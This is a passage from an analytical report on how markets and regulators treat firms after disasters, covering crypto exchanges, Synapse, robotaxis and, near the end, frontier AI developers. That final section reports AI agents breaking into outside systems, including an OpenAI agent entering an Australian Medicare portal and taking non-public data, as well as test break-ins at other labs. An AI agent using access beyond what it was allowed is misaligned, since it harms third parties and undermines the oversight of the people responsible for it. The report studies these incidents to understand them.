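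| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About 9% | About a quarter | Among the largest exchanges |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | About 4% | About 3% | Still the largest exchange |

Customers stayed partly because Binance could afford to repay them and partly because they had trouble finding a substitute. Traders want an exchange with many other traders, where they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price. Binance held $171 billion in assets the day before the theft, while the next-largest exchange, OKX, held about $29 billion. Vincent Liu, chief investment officer of the trading firm Kronos Research, told reporters that anyone who wanted to trade or hedge in crypto would "have to be on Binance". Another trading firm, SQS, kept about a quarter of its trading capital there and planned to cut that by roughly a third but use the exchange as much as before. Claims Journal carried both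 firms' comments.

Binance's share of trading fell from about 48% before the theft to 42% over the following week, while OKX's rose from 11% to 14% and Coinbase's from 9% to 9.6%, according to figures from the data firm Kaiko in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Binance thus lost an eighth of its market share in a week, a larger loss than most airlines suffer after a crash. But withdrawals were frozen for part of that week, so some of the loss may have been temporary. Two weeks after the theft, traders' open positions in Binance's main futures contracts were worth $27.3 billion, more than twice the combined total at OKX and Gate, another competitor, according to EconoTimes' *Binance's $27.274 Billion Open Interest Exceeds OKX and Gate Combined* (2026).

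It is unclear whether the customers who left moved anywhere safer. OKX's gain is evidence of its size and availability, but not of its security. Bybit took in $29 million in the day after Binance reopened, though AsiaOne could not tell how much of the money arriving at competitors came from Binance. Many customers don't move to a competitor. Allium found that before the theft only about a fifth of the money leaving Binance went directly to another exchange, and most of the rest went to wallets that customers controlled. Holding their own money protects customers from thefts at exchanges, but they then have to guard their own keys. In 2026 hackers stole more than $100 million in bitcoin from wallets that customers had secured with devices made by one company, Coinkite.

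Binance had reimbursed its users by early December. Its emergency fund was down to about $500 million, half its intended size, according to Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*. Until Binance refills the fund, customers who stayed have a smaller reserve to cover losses from another theft.

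## FTX and Synapse: collapses that came after the customers' money was gone

Outside hackers robbed Bybit and Binance, but at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the founder's trading firm took the customers' money. Customers' money also went missing at Synapse, which connected apps to banks, and nobody has established where it went. Both companies collapsed within weeks of losing people's confidence, much faster than accidents have removed airlines or robotaxi operators. Customers gained little from this speed because their money had gone missing before most outsiders suspected anything.

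### How FTX used its customers' deposits

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He repeatedly told customers that FTX kept their deposits separate from its own money and would not use them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*), he had FTX's code changed so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. Customers' dollar deposits often went into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. He used customers' money for investments, property and political donations, and to repay Alameda's lenders.

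Customers could not see any of this in the balances on their screens. Investors put more than $1.7 billion into the company and at its peak valued it at $32 billion, a figure also given in Value the Markets' *SBF's Legal Battle*. FTX became the second-largest exchange in the world, advertised during the Super Bowl and hired the quarterback Tom Brady to promote it.

As cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, lenders demanded their money back from Alameda, which repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. Meanwhile Bankman-Fried offered rescue loans to two struggling crypto lenders, BlockFi and Voyager. FTX was in worse trouble than some of the companies it was rescuing, but the downturn made it look even better to outsiders, because reckless firms seemed to be failing and leaving a careful one to take over their business.

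### Nine days in November

On 2 November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. The balance sheet seemed to show that Alameda relied too heavily on FTT, a token that FTX had created (Fortune, 2024). This was roughly like a company backing its debts with its own shares, which would lose value just when the company needed money.

Four days later Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, announced that his exchange would sell its FTT. Customers tried to withdraw about $5 billion from FTX that day. FTX stopped paying on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. John Ray, who took over as chief executive, later told the sentencing judge that he had found 105 bitcoins on the main exchange, which owed its customers nearly 100,000.

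FTX, once worth $32 billion, collapsed in nine days as customers rushed to withdraw their money without waiting for a regulator to act. A leak and a competitor's announcement set off the run. But prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, so customers punished FTX only about three years after it began. Neither FTX's investors nor the two accounting firms that audited its businesses had found the problem.

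Bankman-Fried maintains his innocence. He calls the collapse "a run on the bank" and argues that FTX was solvent because its assets were worth more than its debts. But unlike a bank, which tells depositors that it lends out their money, FTX had promised not to touch its customers' deposits. An exchange that keeps that promise can pay everyone who asks, even in a run. The appeals court rejected the solvency argument, partly because of a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on fraud, according to the technology writer Molly White.

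### What FTX's customers got back

The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture in June 2026, according to the case summary in ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). Bankman-Fried has asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

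On paper, customers have recovered everything. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors, of about $900 million, for the end of July. By then customers with approved claims were due a total of 105% of what FTX had owed them, and holders of small "convenience" claims 120%, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the bankruptcy court valued the claims in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market. It priced a bitcoin at about $16,900:

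1.05 × $16,900 ≈ $17,700

When FTX made its first large payments in May 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $100,000. That was more than five times the full repayment for a customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX.

Even this recovery depended partly on luck. White notes that profits from FTX's stake in Anthropic helped substantially in repaying customers. FTX had paid about $500 million for the stake, and the bankruptcy managers sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. If Bankman-Fried had put the same money into a start-up that failed, customers would have recovered less, although his conduct would have been no worse.

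The managers are also trying to recover $1.76 billion from Binance, and in July 2026 a judge let their suit continue, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*. FTX had paid Binance that sum in 2021 to buy back its own shares. Binance, an early investor, may therefore have been paid with customers' money more than a year before customers tried to withdraw it.

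### Synapse's ledger

Synapse was less famous than FTX, and many of its victims had never heard of it. Apps that offer savings accounts usually have no banking licence, so Synapse connected them with small banks that had a licence but might not have a popular app. The app dealt with the customer, the bank held the money, and Synapse recorded how much belonged to each customer. At one point it served about 120 financial technology companies with two million active users, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*.

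The weak point was the pooled account, known as an FBO account because the bank holds it "for the benefit of" other people. Suppose 10,000 app users have $20 million between them. The bank may see one account containing $20 million, and only the middleman's ledger shows how much of it each user owns. If the account holds only $15 million, the bank cannot tell from its own records whose money is missing.

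Synapse made this harder by using several banks for the same apps. Its founder and chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the bankruptcy court that Synapse might also have mixed customers' money with the apps' funds and its own operating money, according to PYMNTS's *Making Sense of For Benefit Accounts (FBOs) and FinTech's Future*.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, after several important partners had left. On 11 May, during a dispute with its main bank, Evolve Bank & Trust, Synapse cut off the system that its partners used to process transactions, according to Market Realist. People lost access to their savings, and some could not use their debit cards. On 24 May the court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as trustee. Fintech Nexus' *Jelena McWilliams finds $85 million missing in Synapse fiasco* (2024) reported that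 Synapse had dismissed all its employees, so nobody was left to help her interpret the ledger.

Wang (2024) reported for S&P Global that McWilliams had found $265 million owed to customers in Synapse's records, but roughly $180 million held at the four partner banks. She soon widened her estimate of the shortfall to a range of $65 million to $96 million. In a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*, she told regulators that many customers were "unable to pay for basic living expenses and food".

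The banks eventually paid out most of the money they held, but they divided it very unevenly. By November 2024, 13,725 customers of the savings app Yotta had received offers totalling $11.8 million for deposits of $64.9 million, or about 18%. Those figures came from Yotta's co-founder, who was suing Evolve. Evolve said that other banks held the missing money. According to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, the trustee had no budget to investigate the shortfall further, though she concluded that it had existed before the bankruptcy.

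Deposit insurance did not help, because it pays out when a bank fails and no bank had failed. By contrast, Silicon Valley Bank did fail. Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, regulators closed it the next day, and every depositor could use their money again the following Monday. The bank's exit was even faster than Synapse's, but a public agency had the records, staff and money to pay people. Synapse's disorderly exit dispersed the employees who knew the accounts, which left customers worse off than a slower exit might have.

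### What happened to the banks and apps

Yotta, whose customers lost access to their savings, stopped offering bank accounts, and so did Copper, an app for teenagers. Both had chosen Synapse as a supplier, but customers directed much of their anger at them for records that Synapse kept. Few savers could have avoided Synapse even if it had been notorious, because the apps did not display its name prominently.

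Regulators had noticed weaknesses at two of the banks before customers' money was frozen. The FDIC issued an order against Lineage Bank in January 2024 over its work with financial technology companies. In June, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to manage the risks of such partnerships better, based on examinations in 2023. These findings are fair evidence of carelessness because they did not depend on the collapse, but the orders did not protect Synapse's customers in time.

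In August 2025, after Synapse collapsed, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, accused it of failing to keep adequate records and proposed a fine of $1. Synapse was bankrupt and could not have paid a large fine, but even a token one could give victims access to a compensation fund financed by other companies' penalties.

Lineage received a second FDIC order in June 2026, which it accepted without admitting wrongdoing. The requirements concern profits, problem loans, capital and certain deposits, but not the records of app users, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). In September the bank changed its name to Harpeth Bank & Trust and turned towards community banking, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026). Like ValuJet, it survived under another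 name, but it also seems to be leaving the business that caused the trouble.

### Why runs come late

Customers can punish a firm by pulling out their money, but only for losses they suspect. Suppose two exchanges each owe customers $1 billion. The careful one keeps all the coins, while the reckless one secretly lends out $600 million at 10% interest, earning $60 million a year to spend on lower fees and advertising. Customers see that both pay withdrawals on time, so they sensibly choose the one with lower fees.

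If the borrowers then default, the reckless exchange still has $400 million, so it can keep paying until customers have withdrawn 40% of their money. New deposits let it keep paying for longer. When suspicion spreads, the last customers to withdraw lose $600 million. By then the careful exchange may have closed because it lost too many customers to its cheaper rival.

The run protects people who would have deposited money later and stops the firm from adding to its losses. It may also deter owners who expect to be found out. But for existing customers, it mostly determines who bears a loss that has already occurred, and those who are quick and well informed fare better than those who trusted the company.

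A run, even one started by a false rumour, can also ruin a sound firm that can't sell its assets quickly. But FTX's customers' money was gone before they rushed to withdraw it. Synapse's savers had no chance to run because the dispute between the companies had already cut off access to their money.

### Founders who start again

Criminal law has kept Bankman-Fried out of business, but investors sometimes back founders before finding out why their last company failed. Su Zhu and Kyle Davies ran Three Arrows Capital, a cryptocurrency hedge fund that collapsed in 2022 with creditors claiming about $3.5 billion. Less than a year later, they helped launch an exchange for trading claims against bankrupt crypto companies. The exchange closed in early 2024.

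Like Cruise's former chief executive, Pathak moved into robots, co-founding Foundation Future Industries in 2024, the year Synapse failed. Foundation first aimed its humanoid robots at factories and turned to military work in 2025, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Its backers include Eric Trump, a son of the US president. *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) described Foundation as a $3.4 billion company. Focal News found that some of the company's claims did not match official records. A television presenter had announced a $24 million Pentagon contract, but federal spending data showed only $3.22 million in contracts, held by a subsidiary.

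Foundation is now short of cash. It missed its payroll on 30 October 2026 and had not paid its staff two weeks later, according to *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (Economy Media, 2026). It had earlier lent Pathak $4.6 million, reportedly to buy a house. *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a co-founder, Mike LeBlanc, pressed Pathak to repay the loan, lost his job on 25 November and sued. No court has ruled on LeBlanc's allegations. Foundation responded that it had dismissed him for cause, and its largest investor joined the board and declared the board "unified in support" of Pathak.

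Yotta's savers lost money when Synapse collapsed, but the investors in Foundation lost nothing, so they had little financial reason to penalise Pathak. The consumer bureau's case also named Synapse, not Pathak. There are good reasons to let founders try again, since most failures involve no misconduct and the experience can be valuable. But if reckless founders can raise money again within months, counting exits overstates how much risk is removed by closing their companies.

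### Whether the survivors became safer

After FTX collapsed, Binance, OKX, Bybit and other exchanges began publishing proof-of-reserves reports. The exchange shows that it controls certain wallets, and combines all customers' balances into a kind of digital fingerprint that lets each customer check that the total includes their own account. If the wallets hold at least that total, the exchange appears to have what it owes.

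An honest report of this kind would have exposed the shortfall at FTX. But a dishonest exchange could borrow coins for the day of the report, or leave out accounts whose owners were unlikely to check. The report may also omit the exchange's other debts. The accounting firm Mazars produced one for Binance in December 2022 and stopped all such work for crypto companies days later. In March 2023, the US audit regulator warned investors not to treat these reports as audits.

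The reports do not show how well an exchange guards its keys either. Bybit was already publishing such reports before the theft of February 2025, and Binance before the theft of October 2026. The reports probably helped customers trust Bybit once it had replaced the stolen coins, but they do not make theft harder.

The new reports did not end sudden collapses. In 2026 the Polish exchange Zondacrypto, which claimed 1.3 million customers, went offline and left them unable to withdraw their money. According to Fanone (2026), in *Two Bosses of the Same Crypto Exchange Vanished*, the founder had disappeared, and his successor, who said only the founder could reach the money, then disappeared too.

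Progress on bank records has been slower. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed that banks keep or have direct access to records of each person's share of a pooled account, and check them against the money held every day. That would address Synapse's central failure, but the FDIC had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The draft exempted accounts opened by brokers, and Synapse had moved many customers to its own brokerage arm in 2023, so the rule might not have covered part of the problem even if adopted.

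*The 'FDIC illusion'* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that people still trusted nonbank payment companies as much as they trusted banks, although those companies do not offer the same protection for deposits.

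## How quickly and how accurately accidents single out reckless firms

Accidents can clear reckless firms out of a young industry only if they expose the right firms before those firms dominate it. FTX collapsed nine days after a damaging leak, while Uber kept its self-driving unit for 33 months after the death in Tempe. In the cases so far, the companies with the clearest evidence of recklessness left more often than the others, which is some evidence that accidents single out the right firms. But serious accidents are so rare that, in an industry's first years, they reveal little about which of two firms is the careless one.

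### Sixteen companies compared

Months run from the accident, or from the start of the thefts at Mt. Gox and the fraud at FTX.

| Company | Evidence of recklessness | Accident or loss | First outside penalty | Imposed by | Months to exit or return | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Strong | Killed a pedestrian, 2018 | Testing ban | Arizona's governor | Exit, 33 | Aurora |
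| Cruise | Strong | Dragged a pedestrian, 2023 | Permit suspension | Regulator | Exit, 14 | Waymo |
| Pony.ai | Some | Hit a road divider, 2021 | Permit suspension | Regulator | Grew in China | Unclear |
| Baidu | Unclear | Stranded passengers, 2026 | Halt in Wuhan | Authorities | Return, 4 | Nobody obvious |
| Waymo | Disputed | Entered roadworks, 2026 | Freeway ban | Regulator | Still barred on 19 November | Nobody obvious |
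| Tesla | Some | Killed a bystander, 2019 | $243 million verdict | Jury | No halt | Unclear |
| ValuJet | Strong | Killed 110 people, 1996 | Grounding | Regulator | Return, 5 | Unclear |
| Boeing | Strong | Killed 346 people, 2018–19 | Grounding and share-price fall | Regulators and investors | Return, 20 | Airbus |
| Matternet | Little | Drone fell near children, 2019 | Suspended flights | Customer | Return, 8 | Unclear |
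| Amazon's drones | Some | Hit a crane, 2025 | None | Nobody | Return, two days | Nobody obvious |
| Sky Elements | Unclear | Injured a child, 2024 | Suspended waiver | Regulator | Return, 4 | Unclear |
| Mt. Gox | Some | Lost 850,000 bitcoins, 2011–14 | None before it failed | Nobody | Exit, 29 | Other exchanges |
| FTX | Strong | Spent customers' deposits, 2019–22 | Mass withdrawals | Customers | Exit, about 36 | Binance |
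| Synapse | Some | Lost track of savers' money | Lost contracts | Business partners | Exit, start of losses unknown | Nobody obvious |
| Bybit | Little | $1.5 billion theft, 2025 | Mass withdrawals | Customers | No halt | Unclear |
| Binance | Some | $6.3 billion theft, 2026 | Withdrawals | Customers | Return, three days | OKX |

Three of the five companies with strong evidence of recklessness left the market, compared with two of the other eleven. The gap is in the direction the optimists predict, but with so few companies, one at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Evidence of recklessness also tends to look stronger at firms that fail, because prosecutors and bankruptcy trustees then open the firms' files.

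Who acted first depended on the industry. Of the eleven companies that make or operate vehicles and aircraft, public authorities were the first outsiders to penalise eight, though investors reacted at the same time in Boeing's case. A customer acted first only at Matternet. Among the five financial companies, customers or business partners acted first at four, and nobody acted in time at Mt. Gox. Depositors lose their own money, whereas most victims of road crashes were never the company's customers. At Cruise and ValuJet, officials also stopped the service before passengers had much chance to react.

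The authorities usually acted within weeks of an accident but were much slower to act on warnings. Three months before the ValuJet crash, the FAA had a report suggesting that the airline requalify for its licence. The FAA also let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after its first crash.

Spare money predicts survival better than anything else in the table. Alphabet, Amazon, Baidu and Binance could pay for a halt or replace what they had lost, and Bybit could borrow. The pattern is partly circular, as it was for the robotaxi companies alone. Size is a less reliable predictor. It helped Boeing, and larger Bitcoin exchanges closed less often than small ones, but Mt. Gox, which had led its market, and FTX, the second-largest exchange in the world, both failed.

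Concealment affects the timing of the penalty more than the outcome. It delayed the penalty by about three years at FTX and three weeks at Cruise, and made the reaction harsher at both. Boeing's deception of the FAA about its flight control software also came to light, but Boeing survived.

The rarest result is for a safer firm to replace the reckless one. Cruise's exit probably helped Waymo, whose published safety record is much better than Cruise's ever was. FTX's collapse helped raise Binance's share of Bitcoin spot trading to 77%, but Binance pleaded guilty to federal charges a year later.

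### Famous exits and quiet survivals

A company that closes after a disaster becomes a cautionary tale, while one that pays a settlement and keeps operating soon drops out of the news. If the surviving company changes its name, as ValuJet did, people may wrongly remember it as having failed.

People's impressions can be distorted a great deal if they remember closures more often than survivals. Suppose 100 reckless firms have serious accidents and ten of them, or 10%, close. If people remember eight of the closures but only nine of the 90 survivals, they will think that 8 firms in 17, or 47%, closed.

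People can also underestimate how often accidents drive firms out, because start-ups that fold quietly leave little trace, while survivors such as Boeing and Volkswagen are easy to remember. The sixteen companies above are a selective sample too, since each was prominent enough for journalists, investigators or courts to document. Full counts are more trustworthy. In the count of 80 Bitcoin exchanges, most of those that suffered a breach stayed open past the quarter in which it happened. But even a full count of accidents misses the reckless firms that have not had one yet, and there may be many of them.

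### How often the careful firm has the first accident

Suppose a reckless firm has an average of 0.2 serious accidents a year, or one every five years. A cautious competitor has 0.05, or one every twenty. If accidents happen at random at these rates, the chance that the reckless firm has none in its first two years is:

e^(−0.2 × 2) = e^(−0.4) ≈ 67%

The chance that the cautious firm has the first accident is its share of the combined rate:

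0.05 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 20%

A firm four times as dangerous as its competitor will probably go two years without a serious accident, and there is a one-in-five chance that the public will first learn of the industry's dangers from an accident at the safer firm.

Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose half of all firms are reckless and half are cautious, with the same accident rates as before, and an outsider knows only how many accidents a firm has had in five years.

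| Accidents in five years | Chance that the firm is reckless |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One | 65% |
| Two | 88% |

A customer who avoids every firm with one accident will therefore be wrong about a third of the time, and nearly a third of the firms with clean records are reckless. Showing statistically that one firm is less safe than another takes more accidents. If two firms were equally safe, each accident would be equally likely to happen at either, and the first four would all happen at the same firm about 12.5% of the time. The probability falls below the usual 5% threshold only with six in a row. The reckless firm and the cautious firm together average one accident every four years, so six accidents would take about 24 years, and at least one of them would probably happen at the cautious firm.

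Meanwhile, the firms grow. If a reckless firm and a cautious one start out the same size, and cutting corners lets the reckless firm double in size every year while the cautious one grows by 60%, then after five years the reckless firm is 2⁵ = 32 times its original size and the cautious one is 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5 times. The reckless firm is now about three times as large as the cautious one and has more money to survive the accident when it comes.

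Size can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a cautious fleet drives ten times as many miles as a reckless one and has a quarter as many accidents per mile, it has 10 × ¼ = 2.5 times as many accidents, so anyone who only counts accidents will blame the safer firm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied crashes of self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police included 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns. Waymo had driven far more than Zoox, so these totals alone don't show which of the two was more dangerous.

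All of these calculations treat accidents as equally severe and unrelated to one another, and assume that neither firm learns. Their least realistic assumption is that the reckless firm still has 0.2 accidents a year after it has grown. If its accidents doubled each year along with its size, its chance of having none in two years would fall from 67% to 55%, and it would almost certainly have one within five. The cautious firm would have the first accident about 15% of the time instead of 20%. This supports the optimists' view, because fast growth would expose a dangerous firm sooner. But the reckless firm's first accident would typically come early in its third year, when it was already about one and a half times as large as its competitor. The accident would still have to be serious enough to close it.

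### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Self-driving cars are a real example of this problem, because researchers know how often human drivers kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous could still drive a long way without killing anyone, through luck. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which that much luck would have only a 5% chance of happening:

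n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there has been one death and 580 million if there have been two.

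This is the easiest test, and the others take much longer.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so a rate no worse than human drivers' | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

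When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It was adding millions a week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since.

Waymo has not passed the test, which requires no deaths. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes by the time it had driven about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Average American drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over that distance, a difference too small to be meaningful. Waymo says on its safety data page that it has not yet driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around two billion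 miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimated that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that pace it would need about another ten years to reach two billion, though its fleet is growing.

There is much less evidence about the safety of Waymo's competitors. Electrek reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by July 2026. A robotaxi ten times as deadly as the average driver would have a 96% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so the absence of a death so far is almost no evidence that Tesla's robotaxis are safe.

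Frequent software updates make the problem worse. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the new version could be much more dangerous than the last. Waymo pools its miles across versions, arguing that splitting them would leave too few to analyse and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Both positions are reasonable, but if Koopman is right, no version of the software may ever drive far enough to pass the test for deaths.

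In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues objected that their analysis ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take precautions before putting a car on the road, and these already give some confidence in it, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. That earlier confidence comes from inspecting designs and tests, which passengers cannot do.

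Learning about injuries and ordinary crashes takes far fewer than 275 million miles, as the table shows. IIHS needed only about 50 million driverless miles to find that Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers. Learning about rare and terrible harms, though, can take decades.

### Near misses and published crash data

Optimists can reply that near misses and minor crashes happen much more often than deaths, and if they point to the same weaknesses, a regulator or a well-informed customer can spot a careless firm without waiting for deaths. For example, California issued its latest freeway order against Waymo after near misses.

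Published reports also help people tell whether a firm was at fault in a crash or unlucky. Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so it could include companies that do not publish their mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse. The result was similar when Jang left out the company with the most crashes.

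This is progress, and it is much faster than counting deaths. In the United States, however, companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS concluded that it is impossible to know how often the other companies' cars crash. A passenger can therefore compare Waymo with a human driver but not with Tesla or Zoox, and the market cannot favour the safer company without that comparison.

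The companies also write the reports. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and checked the results against the coded fields in the same filings. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the companies' accounts. The coded fields named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the written accounts of 237 of them never mentioned the police. Jang attributes part of the first discrepancy to the model adopting the companies' framing, and a hurried human reader might well do the same.

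Companies report even basic facts differently. Waymo enters "None" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" would find 456, all but one of them Waymo's, and could wrongly conclude that Cruise's driverless cars had never crashed. IIHS researchers sorted the reports by hand, and their full study, *Rise of the machines*, calls that method "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

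Overreaction is also a risk. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge these cars on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported. A video of one of the incidents behind California's order, in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars, did go viral, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Adkins is right about crash rates, but a single incident can expose a particular defect without any statistics. Waymo's cars entered construction zones again after a recall meant to stop them, which is good evidence that the repair had failed. It isn't evidence that Waymo is more careless than its competitors, whose cars hardly drive on freeways without a human supervisor.

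Engineers and regulators learn more from near misses and crash reports than customers do, because they have the time and expertise to study them. The lessons can make an industry safer even if no customers switch firms. The federal government could make the reports more useful to customers by requiring every company to state how many miles its cars drove and how many of those miles were driven with a human driver on board. Until it does, nobody outside Zoox can tell whether ten reportable crashes in four years was a good or bad record.

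## What has happened to AI developers after serious incidents

No frontier AI developer is known to have left the market because of an incident, and those with the most publicised failures have kept growing. Most penalties have come from governments and courts, and many are still proposals or unfinished lawsuits. Customers left one AI company in large numbers in early 2026, but over a military contract rather than an accident.

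These incidents are a weaker test of the market than plane and car crashes, because most of them were not serious accidents in the sense used here. In several, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers, with no reported deaths or large losses. In severity, these break-ins were closer to Waymo's cars driving into construction zones than to Cruise's crash. The worst harms came from chatbots. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people, and several families blame chatbots for a relative's suicide.

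| Incident | Harm | When outsiders learned | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, February 2024 | A teenager's suicide | Lawsuit eight months later | Settlement in January 2026 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A teenager's suicide | Lawsuit four months later | More lawsuits, new parental controls |
| xAI, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts by Grok | At once | Delay to a federal deal |
| xAI, from December 2025 | Sexualised images of real people | Within days | Short bans in three countries, investigations |
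| OpenAI, June 2026 | Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 84 days later | Plans for a regulator and new laws |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Break-in at the AI company Hugging Face | Victim disclosed it on 16 July | Review of past agent activity |
| OpenAI, 19 published cases, mostly May and June 2026 | Varied | Often months later | No separate penalty known |
| Anthropic, four test break-ins | Entry to outside systems | 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Pause in its riskiest training |
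| Meta and Google, test break-ins | Entry to other companies' systems | August and September 2026 | No penalty known |

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor.

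The delay in reporting the breach caused more trouble than the data involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an Australian government inbox meant for tips from the public. In the 84 days between the breach and that email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 55 days, then knew for at least 29 without telling Australia. Government staff did not look at the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

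OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It also apologised and set up an Australian task force. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Guardian later reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties.

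The lasting consequence will probably be new law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, and announced a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". One recommendation was to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027 and has not said how large the fines would be.

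The planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the breach had also intensified scrutiny of new data centres. As in China after Baidu's robotaxis stalled, one company's failure may therefore hurt its competitors nearly as much as the company itself. That could make the industry safer, but it would not move business from a careless firm to a careful one.

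The threat of punishment may also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The Australian agency learned of the break-in from OpenAI, which had found it by going back through old records. The review seems to have recognised this problem. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review asked the government to explore legal protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. A reporting deadline would have helped in August and September, but not in June and July, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in.

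### Break-ins at several developers

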